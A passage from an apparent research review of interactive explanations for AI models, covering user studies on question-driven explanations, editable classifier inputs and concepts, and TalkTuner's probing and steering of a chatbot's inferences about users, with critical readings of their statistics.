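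After exclusions, 53 people remained in the question group and 54 in the report group. The groups did not differ reliably on the first test, but the question group did better on the final one (p of about 0.004). The published statistics imply that a random member of the question group would outscore a random member of the report group about 65 percent of the time on the final test, up from 54 percent on the first. The p-values match a one-sided test, meaning a test for a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.008 for the final scores, still well below the usual threshold.

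People who asked questions simulated the model more accurately, but they did not feel that they understood it better, and they were no more confident in their final predictions. In the loan study described earlier, by contrast, people overestimated their understanding. Average ratings can also hide increases and decreases among individuals. In *Information That Matters* (2024), some participants rated their understanding or confidence lower after researchers answered their questions, perhaps because the answers revealed how much they had not considered.

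Mindlin and colleagues found that report readers' scores on the first test correlated with their scores on the last (a correlation of 0.43), but found no significant correlation in the question group. Many report readers did not change their predictions after the learning phase. They seem to have stuck with their intuitions about who earns a good income, even though they had every explanation.

The main weakness is that the study excluded 93 of its 200 recruits. Some had not finished, had failed attention checks or had rushed. Others had justified their final predictions with "Work Life Balance", a random attribute the researchers had planted, which the explanations consistently ranked as least important. This last rule is a sensible check on attention, but it also removes people for failing to learn, which is part of what the experiment measures. If one format led more people to make this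 mistake, the exclusions would distort the comparison. The nearly equal group sizes are somewhat reassuring, but they don't show that the same kinds of people were excluded from each group.

Mindlin and colleagues also compared 15 people who had improved a lot with 15 who had not improved at all. The improvers asked more questions, particularly about what would happen if one attribute changed. They typically asked which attributes mattered most before asking about single changes, whereas the others more often went straight to single changes and stopped sooner. Both groups rated the single-change answers as the least useful, even though the improvers had asked for them more. More motivated people may simply have asked more questions and also learned more, so teaching the improvers' order to other users might not help them.

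### Letting people change the case

An earlier paper, *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019), found a larger benefit from a different kind of interaction, an input test rather than selection. It tested interfaces for an algorithm that sorted applicants to a graduate school into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. In the interactive versions, people changed an applicant's test scores or grades and watched the decision update. In the fixed versions, they scrolled through ready-made applicant profiles. Half of the interfaces of each kind also had a bar chart of how the algorithm weighted and added up the attributes. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

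The 199 participants then answered 12 questions about the algorithm. Some asked what it would decide about a new applicant, or which of two changes would help an applicant more. Three were about attributes whose names the researchers had hidden, so that people couldn't rely on assuming that higher grades are good. The table gives the averages implied by the published regression results.

| What participants saw | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
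|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed profiles and bar chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable profile | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable profile and bar chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues report that interaction added 2.06 correct answers and 4.75 minutes. Judging by the averages in the table, they compared the adjustable profile with a baseline that combines the fixed-profile group and the control group. Compared with their fixed counterparts, the interactive versions added 1.5 to 1.8 correct answers and a little over four minutes. The gain is still substantial, but people may have learned more partly because they spent longer.

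Letting people vary the inputs also appears to have helped more than showing them the weights in a bar chart. The chart added only 0.6 to 0.8 answers, even though linear models like this one are among the easiest to display. Interaction raised people's ratings of their own understanding by about half a point out of seven, but neither interaction nor the chart affected their trust in the algorithm.

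Mindlin and colleagues object that this experiment didn't test people's intuition beforehand, so the gain might reflect what they already believed. Random assignment should have spread those beliefs fairly evenly across the groups, and hiding the names kept people from using some of them. Such a test would have made the comparison more precise, but its absence isn't a serious reason to doubt the result.

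### Do the results apply to deep networks?

Neither experiment explained a deep network. Cheng and colleagues used a linear model, which multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds up the results. Mindlin and colleagues used a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer.

The explanations in Mindlin and colleagues' interface need only the model's inputs and outputs, so the same questions would work for a neural network that predicted income from the same table. There is no obvious reason people would learn less from clicking questions about the network, though it might follow more complicated rules. Extending the interface to photographs and text would be harder. A photograph has no short list of named attributes to ask about, and an answer such as "this region mattered most" doesn't tell the user what in the region mattered.

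*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* did use deep networks. Its 120 participants looked at heatmaps or outlined regions that explained how three image classifiers had labeled the same five photographs. The classifiers gave identical labels, but on other images their accuracy ranged from 57 to 84 percent. Participants had to pick the most accurate one using only the explanations. Half of them then spent about 15 minutes chatting with what they believed was an AI system, though a human expert typed the replies. The other half reread the explanations for 15 minutes, and then everyone repeated the task.

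| Explanation | Group | Correct choices before | Correct choices after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlined regions (LIME) | Conversation | 38% | 53% |
| Outlined regions (LIME) | Reading | 37% | 40% |
| Heatmap (Grad-CAM) | Conversation | 82% | 92% |
| Heatmap (Grad-CAM) | Reading | 81% | 79% |

With both kinds of explanation, the conversation group improved by 12 points more than the reading group. Ratings of understanding rose by more than one point out of seven after a conversation, but by much less after reading.

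The questions people asked help explain why. Only 42 of the 397 questions asked for other kinds of explanation or for explanations of other cases. Most questions were about basics, such as what a deep learning model is or how the explanation method works. Several participants thought that a heatmap measured the animal's temperature, and one asked whether the system needed a heat sensor. An expert can correct that misunderstanding in a sentence, but people probably wouldn't correct it themselves by looking at the picture for another 15 minutes.

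So the conversation group received new information as well as the chance to ask questions, and a good tutorial might have helped them as much. The test also measures whether people can read an explanation, whereas Mindlin and colleagues tested whether people could predict what the model would do. The researchers chose photographs on which the better classifier had the more sensible explanation. When a good classifier has a strange-looking heatmap, the same training could lead people to choose the wrong classifier.

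Two years later, some of the same researchers replaced the human expert with a chatbot. In *Conversational Explanations*, 60 people talked to a vision-language model trained for this purpose, talked to the original version of that model, or read for 15 minutes. The three groups improved by different amounts (p = 0.007), and the specially trained model helped most. Its training had filtered out many false statements about AI, and its answers were more accurate than the original's. Both chat groups could ask whatever they liked, so accurate answers seem to matter as well as the freedom to ask. With three groups and four explanation methods, each combination had only five people.

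For chatbots themselves, the closest evidence comes from fixed explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing the explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61 to 63 percent. Participants could not ask questions, so the study doesn't show whether asking would help.

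### Whether people then decide better

Asking questions may help people predict a model without helping them make better decisions with it. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people each judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their decision. One group got only the recommendation. A second also had a dashboard with a tab for each of five explanation methods. A third reached the same methods through a chat window with buttons, and a fourth used a version of that chat that steered them toward the reasons they had given for their own decision. The last group typed freely to an assistant built on GPT-4.

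The two right-hand columns cover cases in which a person had initially disagreed with the AI.

| Interface | Minutes | Correct decisions | Switched when the AI was right | Stood firm when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 22 | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Chat with buttons | 52 | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Chat about the user's reasons | 45 | 64% | 52% | 26% |
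| GPT-4 assistant | 62 | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The groups did not differ significantly in correct decisions, and none matched the 70 percent that people would have scored by accepting every recommendation. The explanations made people more willing to accept both good and bad advice, so losses from bad recommendations largely offset gains from good ones. Over-reliance was worst with the GPT-4 assistant. People who used it after starting with the right answer gave that answer up 89 percent of the time when the AI disagreed, compared with 43 percent for people who saw no explanation.

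The chats did not reliably improve understanding, so the experiment is a weak test of whether better understanding leads to better decisions. He and colleagues write in the abstract that the chats improved understanding, but in the results section they report no support for that hypothesis. The GPT-4 group did worse than all the other groups with explanations on an objective measure, which compared the reasons people gave with the factors that had most influenced the AI. He and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that fluent answers strengthen the illusion of understanding, but they added this group after registering their study plan, so the comparison is exploratory. The experiment also had no group that read a fixed report, so it cannot separate the effect of interaction from the effect of having explanations at all.

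*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results from a fairer comparison. The 42 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals with help from a model deliberately trained on too little data. The model was transparent, not a deep network, and everyone saw plots of how each factor affected its predictions. One group could also ask a chatbot about the plots, while the other had written answers to common questions. Both groups made their final predictions without this help, so those predictions tested what they had learned.

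Chatbot users and the group with written answers did not differ significantly on any of three measures. Chatbot users answered 50 percent of questions about the model correctly and identified 34 percent of its weak spots, compared with 47 and 31 percent for the other group. Their own predictions were off by an average of 101 rentals, compared with 98 for the other group and 121 for the model.

Kruschel and colleagues would not expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially, but that seems too strong. With about 21 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.86 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a benefit as large as the one Mindlin and colleagues found. Participants also made little use of either kind of help.

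### Control or pacing

Unlike the report group, Mindlin and colleagues' question group both chose what to read and read it in small pieces. Reading in small pieces might alone explain the question group's advantage, since a page with every explanation on it is a lot to absorb.

Research on teaching makes this a serious possibility. *Using Illustrations to Communicate Differential Privacy Trust Models* (2022), which tested ways of explaining a data-protection technique, found that an animation worked no better than still pictures. The animation played automatically, and the researchers point to earlier work which found that control over pace and direction was a key to making animations effective. Clicking through questions about a model, like pausing an animation, divides the material into chunks and gives learners time to take in one part before the next begins.

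The other experiments fit this account reasonably well. The dashboard in He and colleagues' study showed one explanation method at a time, and Kruschel and colleagues' written help came as separate questions and answers. Both comparison groups already had the material in pieces, and conversation produced no detectable gain in understanding. Mindlin and colleagues, the only ones to compare questions with showing everything at once, were also the only ones to find a clear advantage for questions. The experiments differ in many other respects, so this is suggestive at best.

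Pacing is less likely to explain Cheng and colleagues' result, because their fixed-profile groups also looked at one applicant at a time and moved on when they liked. People who could change the profiles still learned more. Changing a single grade and watching the decision isolates that grade's effect, which is rarely possible with ready-made profiles. Control may therefore matter more when people test inputs than when they choose from prepared answers.

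Mindlin and colleagues suggest that deciding what to ask makes people think harder, but they leave open which part of the interaction helped. A third group could help answer this by reading the same answers one at a time in a fixed order, clicking only to continue. If this group predicted the model as well as the group that asked questions, a step-by-step report would be enough, and it would be cheaper to build than a chatbot. The people who learned least tended to skip the most important attributes, so a fixed order that started with those attributes might even work better than free choice.

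The question group's advantage was roughly half a standard deviation. If pacing accounted for half of that, detecting the rest would take an experiment with more than 200 people per group, about four times as many as Mindlin and colleagues analyzed.

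## Redirecting an image classifier to judge its answer

A birdwatcher whose phone labels a red bird "summer tanager" needs to decide whether that answer is right, not predict how the classifier treats other birds. A fixed explanation might show that the classifier relied on the bird's body, but not what it would have answered if the beak had counted too. The birdwatcher can find out by editing the classifier's internals to change which parts of the photograph count, then running it again.

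### How CHM-Corr identifies a bird

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, introduced CHM-Corr, a classifier that identifies a bird by comparing its photograph with training images. It works in four steps:

1. A deep network turns the photograph into a list of numbers, and the classifier retrieves the 50 training images with the most similar lists.
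2. The classifier divides the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and finds, for each of the 49 patches, the corresponding patch in each of the 50 images.
3. For each training image, it keeps the five most similar pairs among the patches it has scored as important, and adds up their similarities.
4. It ranks the 50 images again by this total, and the most common species among the top 20 becomes the answer.

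If **q**₁ to **q**₅ are the activations of the five patches in the photograph, and **g**₁ to **g**₅ those of their partners in a training image, the total in step 3 is

cos(**q**₁, **g**₁) + cos(**q**₂, **g**₂) + … + cos(**q**₅, **g**₅)

where the cosine is 1 if two activations point in the same direction and lower the more they diverge. If nine of the top 20 images show summer tanagers and no other species has as many, the classifier answers "summer tanager" with a confidence of 45 percent. The explanation consists of up to five training images of that species, with boxes marking the patches that matched. These are the patches that decided the ranking, so the explanation is faithful to steps 3 and 4, though it doesn't explain why step 1 retrieved those 50 images.

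The fixed version of this explanation already helps people somewhat. Nguyen and colleagues had about 60 lay people per type of explanation judge whether predictions about birds were right. Half of the predictions were wrong. People judged 69.7 percent correctly with CHM-Corr's explanations, 65.7 percent with the same training images without boxes, and 65.5 percent with a standard network's answers and no explanation. CHM-Corr's users rejected more of the wrong predictions than that last group (53 percent compared with 41) but accepted slightly fewer of the right ones (86 percent compared with 90). The two classifiers make different mistakes, which may explain some of the difference between these groups. With photographs of everyday objects, people did better without explanations (82 percent) than with CHM-Corr's (77 percent), perhaps because they could recognize the objects themselves.

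### Choosing which patches count

*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) added an interface called CHM-Corr++. Users click squares of the 7 × 7 grid to choose which patches the classifier should use, then see a new prediction with new matching images. They can repeat this as often as they like before accepting or rejecting the *original* prediction.

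In the paper's example, the photograph shows a cardinal. Male cardinals and male summer tanagers are both red, but the cardinal has a thicker beak. CHM-Corr first uses only patches from the bird's body and answers "summer tanager". The user then selects patches that cover the body and the beak, and the classifier re-ranks the 50 training images and changes its answer to "cardinal". The change gives the user a good reason to reject the first answer.

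The edit doesn't change the photograph or the weights, whereas retraining a classifier from regions that people mark would also change its later answers. The user chooses places rather than concepts, so the edit needs no concept labels, which could be wrong. But selecting the beak doesn't fully isolate it, because each patch's activation comes from a late layer of the network and carries information about the surrounding area. The edit also doesn't change step 1, so if none of the 50 retrieved images shows a cardinal, no choice of patches can produce the answer "cardinal".

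### Eighteen experts and 1,400 decisions

To test the interface, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 18 people who knew machine learning and explainable AI, most of them master's and PhD students. The participants made decisions in sets of 20, and many completed several sets. Together they completed 28 sets with fixed explanations and 42 with CHM-Corr++. The researchers drew the photographs from a pool in which CHM-Corr had classified half correctly, so guessing whether it was right would have scored 50 percent.

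People judged 72.68 percent of predictions correctly with fixed explanations and 73.57 percent with interactive ones. When the classifier was right, they accepted its answer 85.21 percent of the time with fixed explanations and 86.79 percent with interactive ones. When it was wrong, they rejected its answer only 60.13 and 59.39 percent of the time, respectively. Interactive explanations therefore didn't reduce over-reliance, but they didn't visibly increase it either, whereas chatting with an assistant did in the loan experiment.

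The small overall advantage may be partly due to chance. The interactive sets contained slightly more correct predictions (53 percent, compared with 51), and people find these easier to judge. Weighting correct and incorrect predictions equally shrinks the advantage from 0.9 points to 0.4.

Participants used the tool, making an average of 1.93 edits per decision. Whether it helped them depended on what happened to the prediction.

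| Original prediction | After the user's edits | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.80% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong species | 75.21% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong species | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right species | 65.43% |

People seem to have trusted the classifier's original answer if it stayed the same after an edit and doubted it if it changed. This worked well when a right answer stayed the same, but when a wrong answer did, people did little better than guessing. They also rejected some right answers because an edit had changed them. In one published example, new patches changed a correct "rufous hummingbird" to "Anna hummingbird".

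The classifier's answers before and after redirection are not independent, because both use the same network and the same 50 candidate images. A wrong answer that stays the same is still reassuring because it resembles a second opinion. An answer can stay the same because the bird is a summer tanager, or because the 50 images include many tanagers and no cardinals, and the user can't tell which.

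Nguyen and colleagues don't report how often each outcome occurred, but the accuracies allow a rough estimate. If the overall figures are weighted averages of those in the table, about 74 percent of right answers stayed the same, as did somewhere between 28 and 47 percent of wrong ones. An unchanged answer is therefore only weak evidence that the classifier is right. Someone who accepted every unchanged answer and rejected every changed one would be correct between 64 and 73 percent of the time, which is no better than the participants did.

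The table doesn't show that the edits caused these differences. A clear photograph of a distinctive bird probably makes both the prediction stable and the decision easy. To separate the effect of the edits from that of the photograph, researchers could let every participant choose an edit but show the result to only a random half.

### How large a benefit could the study have missed?

The published statistics allow a rough confidence interval for the difference between the two versions. The standard deviation was 12.36 points over the 28 fixed sets and 10.42 over the 42 interactive ones. The standard error of the difference is

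√(12.36²/28 + 10.42²/42) ≈ 2.8 points

and the 95 percent interval is 0.89 ± 1.96 × 2.8, or from about −5 to +6 points. The fixed explanations had raised lay people's accuracy by about 4 points over no explanation in the 2022 experiment. Interaction could have added just as much again, or taken it away, without producing a significant result here.

Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the 70 sets as independent. Only 18 people completed them, averaging almost four sets each, and someone who does well on one set will tend to do well on the others. If each person used only one version, and sets by the same person correlated at 0.3 (an assumption, since the paper gives no figure), the interval would run from about −7 to +8 points.

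Nguyen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.749 and conclude that interaction does not always improve accuracy. That wording is fair, but the study doesn't establish that the two versions are equivalent, because the interval is too wide to rule out a difference of 5 points. The study also had no group that tested the classifier by altering the photograph, for example by covering the beak, so it can't show whether access to the classifier's internals adds anything to an ordinary input test.

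### Was there anything left to correct?

Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. First, the birds in these photographs are mostly centered and clearly visible, so CHM-Corr already uses good patches, and people might contribute more in cluttered scenes. Second, the classifier itself is limited. For one chipping sparrow, a user's edits changed the answer from Baird's sparrow to clay-colored, vesper and savannah sparrow, all of them wrong.

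An earlier test of the classifier alone supports the idea that its patches were already good. In the 2022 paper, one variant replaced the patches CHM-Corr selects with patches at five body parts recommended by bird guides, such as the beak and tail. Its accuracy was 81.5 percent, compared with 83.3 percent for the original, and using 15 body parts raised it only to 82.3 percent. A person who changes the patches only when they look odd might still do better than a fixed rule, but the participants were experts in machine learning, not necessarily in birds, and may not have known which patches distinguish one sparrow species from another.

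Even if people add little when a model works under good conditions, they might add more when it meets cases unlike those in its training data. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* tested this idea with linear models rather than deep networks. In one task, a model predicted whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release. It was trained only on defendants aged 25 or older, but participants also judged younger ones. A second task used another set of criminal records, and in a third, participants guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Each task had 1,296 participants. Those with the interactive version could change a defendant's details or delete words from a biography and see the effect on the prediction, but they could not edit the model's internals.

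The models' accuracy fell by about 10 points on unfamiliar defendants and by 7 on unfamiliar biographies. The gap between the models and the people they assisted narrowed, but people did not reliably outperform the model in any task. For both familiar and unfamiliar cases, interactive explanations did not raise accuracy or reduce over-reliance compared with fixed ones. But people rated the interactive help as more useful in both tasks with defendants.

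Interaction may also have drawn attention to the wrong factors. People who had used interactive explanations were more likely to name age as an important factor in one set of criminal records, and race and sex in the other. They were less likely to name prior convictions, one of the best predictors in the first set. Race did correlate with the outcome in the second set, so prejudice doesn't fully explain these answers. But letting people switch a defendant's race and watch the prediction change may well make race seem more important than it is.

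### Editing named concepts

The other explanation is that CHM-Corr's edits couldn't correct the source of many errors. If so, a classifier that lets users edit more of what determines its answer is worth trying. A concept bottleneck model predicts from its concept values alone, so a user who corrects enough of them can change the answer.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested such a model on photographs from the same bird collection. Each of the 342 participants sorted ten photographs into two species of sparrow. The model used six concepts, such as "striped chest" and "white throat", and participants could switch each one on or off with a click. A parallel study asked 363 people to tell fraudulent emails from legitimate ones using vaguer concepts, such as "time pressure". In both studies, the model classified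 eight of the ten items correctly, and participants were not told which. The table shows how often people chose the right class.

| Help from the model | Sparrows | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 76% |
| Predicted label | 79% | 81% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 82% | 83% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, people who could edit the concepts did better than people with no help, but at most one point better than people who saw fixed concepts. This test is stronger than the 2024 one because the sparrow study had about 86 people per group and the statistical models account for repeated answers by the same person. The comparison with unaided people is less reliable because many more people in that group failed the attention checks and were excluded.

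The results of the sparrow study favor interaction more when only the participants who interacted are counted. Of the 86 participants with editable concepts, 30 never changed one. The other 56 scored 86 percent, significantly more than people who saw only the label (p = 0.049). The edits were also mostly sensible. All 86 participants together changed 33 percent of the concepts that the model had detected wrongly, but only 5 percent of those it had right.

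The people who chose to edit may have been more diligent. Bogani and colleagues argue that diligence can't fully explain the result, because leaving out the non-editors made no difference in the email study. That is reasonable, but diligence could matter more with unfamiliar sparrows than with emails, which most people have judged for years. Requiring everyone to make at least one edit would remove the doubt. For now, the two studies suggest that editing is most likely to help when people are unsure of the answer and can easily check the concepts by eye.

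Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, also found that many people ignore the controls. Of the 52 lay participants who could edit concepts in a blackjack game, 23 did so, as did 7 of the 12 participants with dermatology training who judged images of skin conditions. Blackjack players agreed with the model more often on moves where they had edited its concepts (87 percent, compared with 77), without a significant gain in accuracy, which suggests some misplaced trust. The dermatology participants agreed with the model's first answer less often on images where they made edits (66 percent, compared with 82 percent on the others), while the model was right about 70 percent of the time. Because there were so few participants and they chose when to edit, neither result can show how editing affects trust.

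When people's edits made the concept values more accurate, the model's final answer often did not improve, a finding that also applies to CHM-Corr++. A person can correctly identify a feature that the model weights differently than an expert would.

### More edits than people can follow

Some people may leave the controls alone because they don't know what to do with them. In a pilot for the experiment with defendants and biographies, one participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Others may be put off by the number of possibilities. There are about 1.9 million ways to choose just five of CHM-Corr++'s 49 patches, and participants typically tried two.

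Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, studied this kind of overload directly. They recruited 24 people, six for each combination of high or low knowledge of machine learning and of birds. Everyone tried mock-ups of three kinds of explanation for a bird classifier (heatmaps, concept scores and prototypes), each in four versions:

- The fixed version showed the explanation alone.
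- In the filtering version, a slider hid the less important parts.
- In the overlay version, hovering over the photograph or a concept showed which part of the bird it referred to.
- In the editing version, six menus changed features of the bird, such as the color of its wing, and the explanation and prediction changed to match.

Filtering and overlays are forms of selection. The editing version is an input test, but it has the same difficulty as CHM-Corr++, because six menus with two options each produce 2⁶ = 64 different birds, each with its own explanation.

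Participants preferred overlays to both the fixed version (p < 0.01) and the editing version (p = 0.02), and found overlays the easiest way to connect an explanation to the photograph. They rated the editing version highest for excess information, and 12 of the 24 described it as overwhelming. Eleven had trouble working out which of several changes had caused an effect. Most people dealt with this by changing one feature at a time and restoring it before trying the next, which happened in 61 of 72 trials with the editing version.

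Editing had benefits that these preferences don't show. Sixteen people found the fixed concept scores confusing, and six of them worked out what the display meant by changing the bird and watching the scores. One understood why some concepts were crossed out only after changing a color and seeing the bar chart change. Twenty participants said editing helped them understand the classifier's reasoning in general, although the task covered only the most and least important parts of one bird.

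Despite this enthusiasm, ratings of how well people understood the model did not differ significantly between the four versions. With 24 participants, the study could have missed a real difference. Participants also had only about two minutes with each explanation, which especially disadvantages a version with 64 states. The versions differed in content as well as in interaction; for instance, the heatmap with a slider had no color gradient. The study is therefore better evidence about what people find manageable than about what helps them judge a prediction.

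Panigrahi and colleagues draw three recommendations from it. Designers should let people make only one change at a time, so people can see what caused an effect. They should limit the number of possible changes and results to what a person can explore. They should also start from a fixed view that is good enough on its own, since some people will never touch the controls. For CHM-Corr++, this might mean replacing the grid with a few buttons for the beak, wing and tail, and listing the species among the 50 candidates so people know which answers are possible.

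Fewer options would also reduce a risk that Panigrahi and colleagues raise but did not test, which is that someone with unlimited edits can keep editing until the explanation agrees with what they already believe. A birdwatcher who is sure the bird is a cardinal will probably find some set of patches that gets the classifier to answer "cardinal", even if it isn't one.

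## Letting chatbot users see and change what the model infers about them

Someone who asks a chatbot what to wear to a party may get suggestions for dresses without having mentioned their gender. They can't correct the model's assumption until they know it has made one. Correcting it doesn't take the expertise needed to correct a classifier's concepts for a sparrow, since users know their own gender, age and education.

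Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built TalkTuner, an interface that shows four of the model's apparent assumptions about the user beside the conversation. The user can change these assumptions, which TalkTuner does by editing the model's internals.

Asking the chatbot what it infers about a user works poorly. When Chen and colleagues asked for the user's gender in a user message, the chatbot refused to guess in 88 percent of conversations. It did better when they began its reply with a phrase such as "I think the gender of this user is", but across the four attributes its completions were right only 45 to 86 percent of the time. In one example, the middle layers favored the correct gender, but the last two layers overrode it.

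### Reading attributes from activations

To train a probe, researchers need conversations with users whose attributes they know. Chen and colleagues found no suitable collection, so they had two language models write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users. Each user had an assigned age group (child, adolescent, adult or older adult), gender (male or female), education (some schooling, high school or college) or socioeconomic status (lower, middle or upper). The researchers then used GPT-4 to classify the users from the text. Its labels matched the assigned ones for 88 percent of ages, 93 percent of genders and 95 percent of socioeconomic levels, but it often couldn't determine education. The researchers dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations and the resulting probes confused it with sexual orientation.

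The chatbot was LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model in which each activation is a list of 5,120 numbers. To read a user's age, the researchers added the words "I think the age of this user is" after the user's last message and took the activation **x** at the final word. The probe for each category has a list of weights **θ** and gives the probability

p = σ(**θ** · **x**), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

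Each probe separates one group, such as older adults or children, from everyone else. The researchers trained probes at every layer on 80 percent of the conversations and tested them on the rest. Accuracy at the best layer was between 94 and 98 percent, depending on the attribute.

These figures probably overstate how well the probes work, because the instructions for writing the conversations asked for text that reflected the assigned attribute. Real people's writing reflects their attributes less reliably, so Chen and colleagues also tested the gender probe on comments by 3,044 Reddit users. Without further training, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy for men and for women, was 85 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They did not test the other three probes this way.

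Arora and colleagues have begun looking for the same kind of inference in individual neurons. In their test, a user mentions a personal fact and asks for the summary box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about them. Filling in the box requires the model to output its guess about the user. The researchers call the setup relatively contrived and leave a fuller investigation for later.

### Why the best direction for reading was not the best for steering

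TalkTuner changes an assumption by steering. If **v** is a direction associated with, say, older adults, the software replaces the activation **x** with

**x**′ = **x** + N**v**

where N is the strength. Chen and colleagues used N = 8 at layers 20 to 29 and repeated the addition for every new piece of the answer.

The reading probe's weights could serve as **v**, but earlier research had found that other directions steered better, so Chen and colleagues also trained a second set of probes, called control probes. These used the activation at the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence.

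To compare the two, they wrote 30 questions for each attribute, with answers that might depend on it, such as how to style your hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered toward opposite categories such as older adult and adolescent. They counted steering as successful if GPT-4 could match the answers to the categories.

| Attribute | Reading accuracy: reading probe | Reading accuracy: control probe | Steering success: reading probe | Steering success: control probe |
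|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

For all four attributes, the reading probes were better at reading and the control probes were better at steering. Control probes steered the model successfully on 117 of the 120 questions, and reading probes on 105. The difference in reading was much larger on the Reddit comments, where the control probe's balanced accuracy was only 70 percent.

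A direction that is good for reading an attribute can be bad for steering it. Suppose, for simplicity, that an activation has only two numbers. The first rises with the user's age and with the formality of the conversation, while the second rises with formality alone. A probe reads age best by subtracting the second number from the first, which cancels out formality, so its weights are (1, −1). But older and younger users differ only in the first number, a direction of (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) raises the first number but also lowers the second, which can produce a combination that no real conversation would.

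Chen and colleagues saw signs of this problem. When they moved the activations of younger users along the reading direction for "older adult", the results fell outside the normal range of activations, while the control direction kept them inside it. But control probes are also classifiers, so they could have the same flaw. The researchers suggest that control probes steer better because they are trained on activations from just before the model responds to a wide variety of requests, whereas reading probes are trained on activations from just before it names an attribute. Both explanations are plausible, but no experiment distinguished between them. The researchers also moved activations the same distance along the reading and control directions, so the reading probes might have done better at another strength.

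The steering test was fairly lenient. GPT-4 had only two answers to match, so guessing would have succeeded half the time, and the answers came from opposite extremes. Success shows that steering changed the answers in the expected direction, but not that it did so by a sensible amount or without changing anything else. For example, the model originally suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers steered it toward a user of low socioeconomic status, it wrongly claimed there were no direct flights.

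### Nineteen people and three interfaces

In TalkTuner, a panel to the left of the chat lists the four attributes, each with its most likely category and a percentage bar for the model's confidence. All four start as "unknown". Arrows beside each bar let the user set a category to 100 or 0 percent, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer. The reading probes produce the percentages and the control probes make the edits, so the two rely on different directions.

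Chen and colleagues recruited 19 people, 16 of them students or researchers. Participants asked a chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a vacation and an exercise plan. They used a plain chat for one task, a chat with the display for another, and a chat with the display and controls for the third.

After six turns of conversation, the displayed age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time on average. Eight participants were surprised that the model held such information about them or that it was so accurate. That accuracy is less impressive because the participants were similar in age and education. All 19 had at least a college degree, at least 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. If the other two were under 65, a display that always showed "adult, college, female" would have been right 86 percent of the time. The probes weren't given the makeup of the group, so this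 comparison doesn't show that they are useless, but a more varied group would test them much better.

Across all turns, accuracy was 70.4 percent for men and 58.6 percent for women. Six women had longer conversations, and the display showed three of them as male after one asked about camping, one mentioned enjoying outdoor activities, and one wrote that she didn't own any dresses. Chen and colleagues caution that the difference in accuracy may not be statistically significant with so few people.

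The display should be judged by whether it accurately reports what the model assumes about the user, even when that assumption is wrong. One man saw himself listed as female while the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The display was apparently reporting the model's assumption correctly, and he needed to see it because it was wrong. Chen and colleagues observed several cases like this but did not measure how often the displayed values matched the chatbot's behavior.

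Participants liked the interface. On a seven-point scale, they rated their desire to see the model's assumptions in future at 6.11 on average, and their desire to use the controls at 6.00. They were also significantly more willing to use the full version again than the plain chat.

Nearly half of the participants found biased chatbot behavior by using the controls, including some the researchers had not anticipated. When a man planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Another participant got much shorter answers after changing education or socioeconomic status. Three got more detailed answers after changing their gender to male. A woman who preferred the answers she got as a man said it made her sad that the best settings didn't match her own profile. Finding bias often reduced people's trust in the chatbot,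 while seeing correct assumptions increased it.

Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's assumptions about them, and seven worried about privacy, for example that companies might use the information for advertising. One pointed out that poorer users might not enjoy having to set their own status to "low". But another said she would rather see and adjust the assumptions than have them stay hidden.

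Such discomfort seems to depend on the particular inference. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their past conversations. The participants' comfort with 215 inferences averaged 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Average comfort fell to 1.74 for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. Some people wanted to correct wrong inferences, while others accepted a correct one but wanted to restrict who could use it. TalkTuner lets users correct inferences but not restrict who uses them. Monteiro and colleagues' tool worked from chat histories rather than activations, so it shows what a model *could* infer about someone, not what affected a particular answer.

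### Did people understand more or get better answers?

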